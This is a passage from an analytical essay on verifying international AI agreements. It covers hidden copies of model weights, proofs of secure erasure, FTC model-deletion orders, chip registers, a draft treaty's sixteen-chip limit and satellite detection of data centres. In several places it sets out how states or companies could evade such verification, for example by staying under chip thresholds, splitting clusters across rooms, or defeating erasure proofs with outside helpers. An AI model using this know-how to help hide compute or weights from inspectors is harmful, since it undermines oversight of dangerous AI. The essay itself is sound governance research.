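or at least 20 chips, and running it takes some extra memory. Serving millions of users takes far more. Baker and colleagues build their approach on this fact. If every declared large-scale use of chips follows the rules, and there are no undeclared large-scale uses, then all large-scale uses follow the rules, however many copies exist.

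That reasoning is valid and a good argument for watching chips instead of files, but it does not cover small uses. A company that wanted to replace thousands of researchers would need a large data centre. A group that wanted a model's help to design a weapon or break into a network might need only twenty chips, which fit into three ordinary AI servers.

Chip monitoring would also have to detect violations quickly. A state needs days to make bomb components from plutonium metal, but a state with a hidden copy of a model's weights and a declared data centre could load them onto its chips in a few minutes. Mittelsteadt cites Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who said verification should detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively". Monthly visits to a data centre could not meet that standard, so the monitoring would have to be continuous.

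People are another source of evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective, partly because they have strong precedents and can test many kinds of claim. How well they work depends on how many people know the secret. Suppose each of them has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. If 500 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is

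1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

Training a leading model in secret would involve hundreds of people, while keeping a copy of one might involve a handful. If only five people know about a copy, and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 4.9%. More people would know once the holder started using the copy, because people have to run the machines and act on the answers. Witnesses are therefore more likely to expose a copy in regular use than one in storage.

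*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* acknowledges that monitoring all copies of a deployed model is difficult. One approach it presents as promising is to use strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and to monitor that data centre closely. Inspectors would know how many copies existed because they had watched the model since its creation and none had left. Nuclear inspectors call this continuity of knowledge, and it is probably the best answer to copying for models that developers have yet to train. It does not help with models that have already spread across several sites.

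A gap in monitoring is also much harder to make up for with model weights than with nuclear material, where inspectors can respond to a broken seal by measuring the uranium again. If the monitoring of a data centre fails for three hours, that is long enough to send out a one-terabyte model. Inspectors can later check that every declared file is still there and that each hash matches, but no measurement of those files can show whether another copy was sent out during the gap. Unless other records settle the question, the doubt will last as long as the model matters.

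### Governments hid physical stocks too

A defender of AI declarations can fairly point out that no inspector has ever proved a list complete. Iraq, Libya and Syria all hid weapons or weapons programmes from inspectors, and the United States could not account for 2.8 tonnes of its own plutonium. Governments accepted the nuclear and chemical treaties anyway, so it would be unreasonable to demand certainty from AI agreements.

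But the amount of doubt that remains after a search makes a difference. In the earlier example, inspectors had an 80% chance of finding a secret plant, so finding nothing cut their suspicion from 10% to about 2.2%. Now suppose that they have the same suspicion about a copy of a model and would find it only 10% of the time. After an unsuccessful search, the chance that it exists is

(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90) ≈ 9.1%.

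The search has barely changed anything. Nobody knows the detection rate for hidden copies, but a stored file reveals so little that the rate seems unlikely to approach that for an enrichment plant.

The older treaties can also work despite small omissions, but a holder with one undeclared copy of a model can run as many copies as their chips allow.

Even a weak system could discourage some cheating, an aim that Mittelsteadt lists alongside detection. A government that keeps an undeclared copy takes a risk every year, because a witness may come forward or an intelligence agency may break into the right network. If the risk of exposure is 10% a year, then over ten years it adds up to

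1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

That might deter a government that had a lot to lose and expected little from the copy, but it is less likely to deter one that expected the copy to be decisive within the first year.

### Whether a hidden copy loses its value

AI models become obsolete much faster than uranium-235, which will be as useful in a bomb a century from now as it is today. The largest version of the LLaMA model that leaked in 2023 had 65 billion parameters. Kimi K3, which anyone can download, is more than forty times larger and far more capable. Nobody would now take a serious risk to keep a secret copy of LLaMA. If freely available models always caught up with the leading one within a year, a copy hidden today would give its holder an advantage for at most a year, after which inspectors could stop worrying about it.

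This reply is strong if the concern is competition, because competition depends on who has the better model. It is weaker if the concern is what a model can do, because a model that can help somebody make a dangerous virus can still do so after better models appear, unless vaccines and other defences have improved. An old model probably loses some of its usefulness for hacking, though, as software makers fix the flaws it can find.

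Old weights can also be a good starting point for new ones. According to The Decoder, the leaked Mistral file, a compressed version of an old model, did better in some tests than the strongest version of Mistral Medium, one of the company's newer models, and in one test beat every language model except GPT-4. A state with a hidden copy could improve it with far fewer chips than it would need to train a model from scratch.

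The reply also assumes that everybody else keeps moving ahead, which an agreement might be meant to prevent.

| Type of agreement | What honest members may have | What a hidden copy adds |
|---|---|---|
| Members declare their models, and progress continues | Better models every year | Less and less, as newer models overtake it |
| Members stop at the present level | The same model, under inspection | Use without inspection, for as long as the halt lasts |
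| Members delete their most capable models | Only weaker models | A lead over every honest member |

Under a halt, the copy keeps its value because no newer model overtakes it. Its value may even rise, because the hardware needed to run it would get cheaper every year unless the agreement also stopped progress in chips. A holder who could afford to run ten copies at the start might later be able to run a hundred.

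The incentive to cheat is greatest when members have to delete their best models, because a hidden copy would be very useful to the only government that still had one. It would be of little use if that government's rivals all had something better. Each member would know that the others had this incentive, and if none could show that it had deleted every copy, even a government that wanted the agreement to succeed might keep one as insurance.

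## Deleting declared weights and what it can prove

If governments agreed to delete their most capable models, they would have to set a deadline for each model, rather than for percentages of a stockpile as the chemical convention does. Members might, for example, delete every copy of their most capable model by June and every copy of the next most capable by December. Under a 45% target, a company with 200 copies of a model could comply by deleting 90, but it could still do everything it could before, and it could restore the 90 copies overnight.

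A government that reports a model deleted could be claiming that it has erased a particular file, that a particular device now holds nothing else, or that no copy exists anywhere. These claims need very different evidence.

### Erasing one file

When somebody deletes a file, most computers only remove its entry from an index and mark the space as free. The data stays on the drive until something overwrites it. Solid-state drives often write new data to a different location, so even an attempt to overwrite a file can leave the old data in place. Inspectors would therefore check the file's hash to confirm that it was the declared model, then watch the operator overwrite the whole drive or grind it up. This would show that one copy was destroyed, but backups, versions saved during training, and copies in the memory of chips running the model could remain.

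A developer might offer to keep a model but remove something dangerous it had learned, which is called machine unlearning. This is harder to check than deleting the file. The most straightforward reliable method is to retrain the model without the relevant data, which is expensive, and cheaper methods only approximate the result. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model can pass one test of unlearning and fail another, so a developer could publish only the test its model passed. A developer could also manipulate some tests to confirm a removal that never happened.

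### Filling a device with random numbers

*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) describes a way to prove that a device has been fully erased. The paper deals with small wireless sensors, such as those that monitor water and power networks, which might contain malicious software. The method fills the device's entire memory so that no such software can remain, rather than searching for it.

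The inspector's computer generates enough random bits to fill the device's writable memory and sends them to the device. The device stores them, overwriting whatever was there, and then sends them back. Because random data cannot be compressed, a device that kept some of its old contents would have had to discard an equal amount of the new data, and could reproduce the missing bits only by chance.

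Take a 20-terabyte drive that holds a one-terabyte model. If the owner keeps the model, only 19 terabytes of random data will fit, and eight trillion bits will be missing. The chance of guessing just 100 of them correctly is

(1/2)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 8 × 10⁻³¹.

Sending everything back is slow, so Perito and Tsudik also let the device return a short checksum computed from the data and a random key. The key is the last part of the data to arrive, so the device cannot start calculating until it has stored the rest. With an ordinary hash, the device could calculate as the data arrived and discard the data. In their test on a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, sending the data took about 59 seconds, and the fastest checksum took another 28.

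Inspectors could also ask for the data at a random sample of locations. In the example, the model takes up 5% of the drive, so each question has a 5% chance of landing on data the owner had to discard. The chance of surviving 200 questions is

0.95²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000035,

or about one in 28,500. Encrypting the model would not help the owner, because the inspectors are checking for their own data and don't need to recognise anything else. The drawback is that the device has to be completely emptied, including any hospital records or customer files that happen to be on it.

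The proof assumes that inspectors know how much memory the device has, that nobody has altered the hardware, and that the device answers without help. A drive labelled as 20 terabytes that actually stores 21 could have room for both the random data and the model. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, point out that these proofs are "trivially defeated" if another machine can work out the answer. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025), every software-based method up to 2019 assumed that nobody outside could interfere. Bursuc and colleagues relaxed this condition, requiring only that the link to any outside helper be relatively slow.

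This method does not cover devices that the inspectors have not been shown, because it works by filling a known amount of storage. Inspectors could fill every drive they know about with random numbers, and the owner could still copy the model back the next morning from a spare drive in an employee's desk drawer.

### Wiping an AI server

The engineering firm Amodo Design has tried to apply this idea to AI hardware, as samdorey reports in *Memory Wipes*. A full rack of AI servers may hold 500 terabytes in all, and sending that much random data over a 400-gigabit connection would take

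500 × 10¹² × 8 ÷ (400 × 10⁹) = 10,000 seconds,

or nearly three hours. Amodo instead used the method of Bursuc and colleagues, in which the inspector sends a short starting number and the machine computes its own filler from it.

Each filler value is a hash of earlier ones, so a cheat who discards a value has to recompute a long chain to get it back. The inspector asks for values at random locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer. In Amodo's tests, the server's main processor could calculate about 40,900 hashes in that time. The firm arranged the chains so that recovering a missing value would take at least 65,536 hashes, too many to finish within the time limit.

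Amodo ran the whole procedure only on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer, where it cleared an attached drive and more than 1,900 of about 2,000 megabytes of memory. It also measured hashing speeds on a server with Nvidia H200 chips. Based on those speeds, samdorey estimates that wiping the working memory of one tray of newer GB200 chips would take 43 minutes. Wiping the tray's 15 terabytes of storage as well would bring the total to about a day, because drives slow down once their fast section is full. Amodo's one-terabyte test drive took about 95 minutes to fill.

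samdorey expects that less than a gigabyte would have to remain unwiped, for essential software. That is about a thousandth of a one-terabyte model, though a small distilled model with two billion parameters, stored at four bits each, would just about fit.

Inspectors have to wipe all the machines at the same time, or the owner could move the model from one to the next ahead of them. A time limit of one millisecond is also too long, because a machine elsewhere in the building could supply a missing value in that time. Inspectors would need a much shorter limit, or would have to disconnect everything they were not wiping.

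*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) finds that even Nvidia's H100 has no tamper-evident record of its use, and that whoever controls the host computer can reset or forge its counters. Inspectors therefore can't simply rely on a chip's own reports to learn what it contains. The paper tests other ways to see what a chip is doing. One measures how fast the chip can hash some data, which indicates whether the data is in the chip's own memory or elsewhere. The paper describes such measurements as heuristic indicators and does not claim that they prove anything.

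Wiping devices could support the claim that no copy of a model exists anywhere if inspectors had kept continuity of knowledge of the model inside one data centre since its training. Wiping every device there at the same time would then remove the last copy. This would have to include the network switches, which also have memory and which Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe.

### Companies that had to delete their models

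American regulators have ordered companies to delete models since 2019, and have mostly relied on the companies' word that they complied. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, first issued such an order in its case against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The company had to delete any algorithms derived from data it had improperly collected from Facebook users.

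In 2021, the FTC settled with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 90 days to delete any model it had developed even partly from its users' facial images and similar data. The company then had to confirm the deletion in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The FTC could ask for further sworn reports, inspect records and interview willing employees, but the deletion clause did not require anyone to examine the company's computers. The clause also let the company keep material that a court or another law required it to preserve, as long as it told the FTC what it had kept and why.

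Everalbum later changed its name to Paravision. In the compliance report due a year after the order, Paravision wrote one sentence about the deletion, stating that it had submitted its written statements on time.

In 2022 the FTC announced that WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had to pay a $1.5 million penalty and destroy algorithms derived from data that its app had illegally collected from children. Again, the company had 90 days to comply and had to swear that it had done so.

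The FTC's 2023 order against Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition in its shops, also covered copies outside the company. Rite Aid had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and direct third parties to do the same. According to the HIPAA Journal, it had 45 days to delete its own images and 60 days to identify who else had received them. The FTC had accused Rite Aid of checking many of its contractors only orally and keeping no documents, so its list of recipients may not have been reliable.

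In the most recent case, a company reported deleting data and models without a deletion order. In March 2026 the FTC settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014. In April 2026 Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of anything, certified that it had deleted three million photos. It also told a congresswoman's office that it had deleted any models trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). It did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models there had been or how long it had used them. Deletion orders may become rarer. On the day of the settlement, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said that deletion remedies "are viewed as the more extreme measures", Law360 reports.

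When a company has broken privacy law, its sworn statement that it deleted a model is reasonable evidence. Lying in the statement is a crime, several employees will usually know the truth, and the company cannot openly sell a model it was forbidden to keep. A government's statement is weaker evidence, because a government that kept a model for hacking or weapons research would not need to sell it, and no foreign court could prosecute its officials for perjury.

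### The Guardian's computers

In 2013 the British government threatened the Guardian with legal action unless the newspaper surrendered or destroyed its copy of secret documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency. The editor, Alan Rusbridger, told officials that other copies existed in the United States and Brazil, but the government still insisted. On 20 July, Guardian staff used angle grinders and drills to destroy the computers in the basement of their London office, while two technicians from GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, watched.

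The technicians could be confident that nobody would recover the files from those machines, but the newspaper kept reporting from New York. Officials had also said they were worried that foreign spies might get at the London copy, and destroying it removed that risk.

### Why burning nerve agent achieves more

Incinerating a tonne of sarin destroys it, and a state that wants to replace it has to obtain the ingredients and make more. Overwriting a drive permanently erases the model weights stored there, but the model still exists if another copy survives.

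Destroying part of a chemical stockpile is useful even when the declaration is false. If a state with 1,000 tonnes hides 100 and burns the rest under inspection, it has lost nine-tenths of its arsenal. A company that hides one copy of a model and deletes the other 199, however, can restore them all within a day.

If every copy disappeared, deletion would be much more like burning sarin. To recover the model, the developer would have to pay for the whole training run again. It would still have the training data and code, just as a chemist still knows how to make sarin. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this by requiring states to destroy or convert their production plants as well. An AI agreement would similarly have to cover saved versions and distilled copies, and limit new training runs.

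### Whether staged deletion could still help

Deleting weights in phases would reassure rivals much less than the phased destruction of stockpiles under the Chemical Weapons Convention does, because a member with a hidden copy could meet every deadline just as an honest one could.

Members could get more from the stages if each one required even a cheat to give up something valuable. They might first withdraw the model from public use, which customers would notice at once and which could cost a company a lot of revenue. Next they would stop running it in declared data centres, and finally wipe the machines under inspection. A cheat could still have the file, but would have given up its most profitable uses. With fewer legitimate copies, thieves would also have fewer places to steal one from, even if nobody can prove that the deletion was complete.

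A deadline would also make the legal position clear. A copy of the model on a company's server might be ordinary before the deadline, but any copy after it would be a breach, so an engineer who found one could report it without first working out what it was for. The Everalbum order also worked this way, since the company became liable to civil penalties if it broke the order's terms.

Members should not start deleting weights before inspectors arrive. Iraq destroyed weapons without witnesses in 1991 and could never prove it afterwards. Inspectors would at least need to record each file's hash. To recognise a fine-tuned version later, they would also need some of the original weights, but keeping a full copy would defeat the purpose of deleting the model. They could instead keep a random thousandth of the weights under seal. For a model with a trillion parameters, that is a billion numbers,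 which is far too few to run the model. It is probably enough to recognise a closely related model, unless somebody had deliberately rearranged that model's weights.

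## Proposals that count chips instead of model copies (2025 and 2026)

Wiping a machine proves something only if inspectors know the machine exists. Many AI verification designs published since 2025 therefore start from a list of AI chips, and inspectors examine the weights only after they have found the chips. Chips have some of the physical properties that nuclear accounting relies on. Nobody can copy a chip over a network, and a company that ships 500 chips has 500 fewer.

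### Keeping accounts of chips

Suppose a data centre starts a quarter with 24,000 chips, receives 3,000, ships 500 and destroys 120 under supervision. It should then have

24,000 + 3,000 − 500 − 120 = 26,380 chips.

Chips, like the numbered fuel assemblies in a reactor, are separate items with serial numbers, so they can be counted without measurement error. If inspectors count one fewer chip than declared, either a chip is missing or the records are wrong.

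Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for an AI counterpart to each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a country's nuclear programme. One of them is the physical inventory listing, in which a plant itemises all its nuclear material by type, quantity, form and location. Krawec matches this with a confidential report that would list the hardware in a data centre, including its chips, memory, storage drives, networking equipment and cooling systems, but not the files stored on the drives.

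Krawec rates this tool's feasibility as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand such reports. Krawec rates voluntary reporting by AI companies as medium. A shared database of public information, such as company announcements, patents and shipping records, is rated high because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. The obstacle to a chip inventory is therefore mainly political, since cloud companies already have to know which chips they own, at least to insure them and replace broken ones.

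Some of the technical groundwork exists too. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) cites reports that by December 2025 Nvidia had built software to verify where its chips are, and that a US House committee passed a Chip Security Act in March 2026.

### Checking what the chips are doing

A register records where chips are but not what they are computing. Baker and colleagues divide the remaining work into checking the uses that a company or state has declared and looking for undeclared uses.

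For a declared use, inspectors would confirm that the company produced its models and their outputs as it described, and then test whether the models, data and code meet the rules. The owner of a data centre that inspectors know about could also run an undeclared job alongside the declared ones. Other undeclared uses could take place in a hidden data centre or across many scattered chips.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could, if fully built, detect violations without the others.

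| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps traces of its work for confidential analysis | A state may not trust the chipmaker, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted read the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
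| Power meters and other sensors | Trusted computers repeat parts of the declared work, and sensors help show whether it accounts for everything the chips did | Some technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
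| National intelligence | Governments spy on one another | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The sensor layer comes closest to a nuclear material balance, with computing in place of plutonium. Take a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips, each capable of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. In 30 days they could perform at most

10,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 2,592,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

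Real jobs achieve only part of this maximum, because chips spend time waiting for data. If the owner declares work that used 40% of it, inspectors have to judge whether the chips did more. An error of four percentage points would be about 10²⁴ operations, enough to train GPT-3 three times. Small percentage errors cause the same difficulty at large plutonium plants. Baker and colleagues list estimating a job's expected efficiency and power draw among the engineering problems still to be solved.

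They think that governments could eventually be confident in such a system, but that cheats will probably be able to get around the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The three layers that rely on people could start much sooner, but they may fail together. A government that picks a few loyal engineers and keeps them away from foreigners weakens both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, and probably makes spying harder too.

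### What could be ready within a few years

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues give the most detailed estimate of feasibility. They judge that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Even then, they expect only limited verification for AI in weapons and other mobile devices.

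Their plan uses cryptographic commitments, which are short strings, much like hashes, that each identify a piece of data without revealing it. Equipment in a company's data centre would produce commitments for the code, data and weights as the chips worked. The company would later supply the originals to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and inspected. Computers there would confirm that the originals matched the commitments, test them against the rules and release only the result.

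Harack and colleagues consider two sources for the commitments. The first is the "confidential computing" features already in some leading chips, which can prove what program is running while hiding the data from outsiders. The second is new equipment attached to the network cables. They think engineers might design and install this equipment after as little as several months of focused work, whereas new chip features would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips.

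This optimism deserves some weight, because Harack and colleagues deliberately made the problem hard by assuming that developers could train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms would quickly reduce the computing needed. But the commitments come only from data centres that inspectors can enter. The plan relies on satellite images and intelligence work to find the others, which Harack and colleagues say would limit a state's ability to get away with an incomplete declaration. Even if it is feasible to verify every declared data centre within five years, it could still be impossible to show that the list was complete.

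### A draft treaty with a sixteen-chip limit

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute give the fullest example of a chip declaration in their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until researchers know how to do it safely. They acknowledge that governments currently lack the political will to sign such a treaty.

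The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, which is slightly less than DeepSeek-V3 took. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The draft also bans further training of existing models if it takes more than 10²³ operations.

To enforce these limits, every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models. Each member would submit a register of the chips within 120 days of the treaty taking effect and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, as well as the connections between them.

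Several rules keep the accounts accurate between updates. A member must give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and inspectors may watch the move. Broken chips count as working ones until the treaty's technical body has certified their destruction, so a member could not explain a shortage by saying it had already destroyed some chips, as Iraq said of its chemical weapons.

Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory. Scher and colleagues consider this practical because the industry is concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, two or three companies dominate the specialized memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

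An appendix describes how quickly authorities might find existing clusters. The last column shows how long each cluster would need for 10²⁴ operations.

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Authorities find clusters of this size by | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | 2.8 hours |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 11.7 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
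| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

Authorities would find each cluster at about the time it could finish a banned training run, or slightly before, except at the largest sites, which intelligence agencies probably know about already. The schedule works less well for the lower limit on existing models. A cluster of 100 chips could reach 10²³ operations in about 12 days, almost three months before anybody expected to find it. The schedule is also in some tension with the treaty text, since it allows two years for the smallest clusters and the treaty requires them all to be registered within 120 days.

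The draft's challenge inspections are weaker than those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled them. Under the chemical treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it, whereas under the draft every member of the Executive Council must approve it. That council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory, and those are the two countries where a hidden cluster would matter most. Both could still use their intelligence agencies, but satellites and spies don't have an inspector's legal right to enter a building.

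### What fits below the limit

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so sixteen of them hold

16 × 80 = 1,280 gigabytes, or 1.28 terabytes.

Two ordinary servers with eight chips each, which nobody would have to declare, could just hold a one-terabyte model, leaving 280 gigabytes for the temporary data that the chips need while they answer questions. If each conversation took up 4 gigabytes, the servers could handle about 70 at once, which is far too few for a public service but plenty for a small group with a dangerous purpose.

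The limit is looser than this calculation suggests, because it counts operations per second and not memory. Scher and colleagues chose speed because it matters most for training. Running a finished model depends much more on memory. Nvidia's H20, a chip it designed for the Chinese market under American export rules, has 96 gigabytes of memory but only about 15% of the H100's speed. By the draft's definition, 107 of them are just within the limit, and they hold

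107 × 96 = 10,272 gigabytes.

That is room for six copies of Kimi K3. A rule meant to control who can run a model, rather than who can train one, would also need to limit memory.

This undermines some of the draft's aims more than others. It does little to weaken the ban on large training runs, since sixteen H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. The draft does not try to stop people from running existing models, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can prevent the use of published weights. Mass use of a secret model would still need thousands of chips.

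The limit on further training is easier to evade. Sixteen H100s could reach 10²³ operations in about 73 days, so a group with a hidden copy of a leading model could break the limit using equipment it was allowed to keep at home. An agreement to delete dangerous models would be even easier to evade, because anyone who had kept a copy could use it immediately without appearing on any register.

A cheat might also link small clusters together. Reaching 10²⁴ operations in 30 days would take about 390 H100s, which could be divided among 25 rooms at a total cost of around $12.5 million. The draft forbids members to network small clusters in this way and restricts research into training methods that would make it efficient. At present, slow connections between the rooms would leave the chips idle some of the time. If that idle time became small, as Harack and colleagues assumed, inspectors would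 have to find 25 rooms with two servers in each.

Scher and colleagues knew that their plan depended on existing models not being too dangerous to run. In August 2025, they wrote that those models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much by themselves. They warned that once a model can cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments have to control its use as well as its training.

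### Finding chips that nobody declared

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, compared eight proposals of this kind, including the draft treaty, and examined where they would fail. In their analysis, a hardware-based agreement has to stop people from using monitored chips to break the rules, bring every new chip into a monitored facility, and find existing chips that are hidden.

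Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitored chips to remain controllable however little computing a violation takes, because inspectors know where each one is and can, as a last resort, cut the power to the building. New chips are also fairly manageable while a handful of factories make them all, since governments could halt production if tracking failed. Hidden chips become harder to find as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls, because the facility gets smaller and more ordinary buildings resemble it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips would fail first, and that the proposals they studied pay more attention to monitoring known ones.

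The paper covers only technical feasibility. It assumes that states would carry out the rest of the agreement properly, and it leaves out legal and commercial obstacles, which might cause trouble sooner than technical ones.

#### How many chips researchers can already trace

Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Of 20.2 million leading AI chips, Epoch AI could assign 15.7 million, or about 78%, to a particular company. Another 1.12 million belonged to Chinese companies as a group, and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

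Copies of a model have no such limit, but the limit on chips is not very firm. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that the organisation assigns chips to owners using company disclosures, press reports and analysts' estimates, without checking serial numbers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents for the chips Google designs for itself. The difference of 1.4 million is almost as much computing power as the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has 1.475 million according to Epoch AI's *Data Centers*. Google's total could therefore omit a very large cluster and still fall within the published range.

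Inspectors with access to sales records and serial numbers would do much better than this, but smuggled chips would remain a problem. Epoch AI leaves them out of its Chinese total, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had delivered. Koopmanschap and Barten report this as Epoch AI having located facilities with only 15% of the chips, but the figure is a share of computing power, not of the number of chips.

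The 15% figure is now out of date. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power at 86 sites by September 2026, and it covered 99 sites by late November. The rapid rise suggests that the 15% reflected how much work the researchers had completed more than how much they could find.

But these are mostly sites that nobody was trying to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says its researchers find data centres through company announcements, news reports, databases and social media as well as satellite images. Globaïa's *The Build-out* points out that only three of the 86 sites were in China, and attributes this to a lack of open sources there. Epoch AI could measure a Chinese site once it knew about it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that a data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000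 H100-equivalents. This is good evidence that outsiders can check the size of a declared data centre, but much weaker evidence that they could find a secret one.

#### What a satellite can recognise

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat that it has to remove, so Koopmanschap and Barten looked at how the cooling equipment changes with the size of the data centre.

| H100-equivalents | What is visible outside | What else looks like it |
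|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (about 10 megawatts) | Cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery beside a fairly small building | Very little |
| 1,000 (about 1 megawatt) | Air-cooled units on the roof or the ground | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 (about 100 kilowatts) | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Equipment found on 43% of American commercial buildings |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts. In the test they rely on, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above that size but missed all four smaller ones in the sample. They acknowledge that this is a single analysis from open research, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

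Electricity records have the same problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. Between 10,000 and 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts. At the IAEA's pace of about 3,000 verification activities a year, an AI inspectorate would need up to ten years to visit each of these once. These figures include only known data centres, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much electricity as a 100-chip cluster.

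All these figures assume that the owner has not tried to hide anything. A state that did try might put the cooling equipment inside a factory that already gives off a lot of heat, and might also avoid the public electricity grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the power demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, and notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce that much. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers the seabed as a hiding place, though it was unclear whether anyone could build there on the scale that leading models need. Koopmanschap and Barten think that 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but that inspectors could not rule out a deliberately hidden site of between 10,000 and 100,000.

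### As violations need fewer chips

The size of the facility that inspectors have to find is shrinking. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model of a given ability to a third every year. If a certain ability takes 10,000 chips today, it would take 1,000 in about two years and 100 in about four. Chips are becoming more efficient as well. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives an improvement of about 1.6 times a year in performance per watt. Together, these trends would reduce the electricity needed by a factor of

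3 × 1.6 = 4.8 a year.

A violation that needs a 10-megawatt site today would need one megawatt after about a year and a half, and 100 kilowatts after about three years. By then, satellite images would show only a container with an air conditioner.

The draft treaty tries to slow this down by banning research that would make training more efficient or chips faster. Inspectors would then have to verify what researchers are working on, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to help. Eight are aimed at secret projects, and include rewards for whistleblowers, international search warrants and sting operations. Twelve, such as resident auditors and automatic code reviews, apply to organisations that have declared themselves likely to do such research. Five monitor what declared chips are used for, and three try to stop the spread of algorithms and of models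 that can do AI research. Scher notes that five of the 28 do not verify anything in the usual sense, though they might make violations less likely.

Scher puts the number of researchers who matter at thousands or tens of thousands, which is few enough to monitor. A legal ban would also discourage most of them. Scher guesses that the total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative.

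Small experiments are much harder to control. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic improvements behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had made about half of them with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Eight is half of what the draft treaty would let anyone keep without declaring it, and Scher considers a cluster that small effectively undetectable. Some ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would eventually need more chips to test them, which would give inspectors another chance to detect the work. But a secret project could run large tests on only a few promising ideas.

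Scher also expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time such an agreement takes effect. Governments would then have to keep track of the models that can do this work. Scher points out that these models are trivial to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, especially if they are small enough to run on home computers. Governments could no longer avoid the problem of counting copies by listing chips instead.

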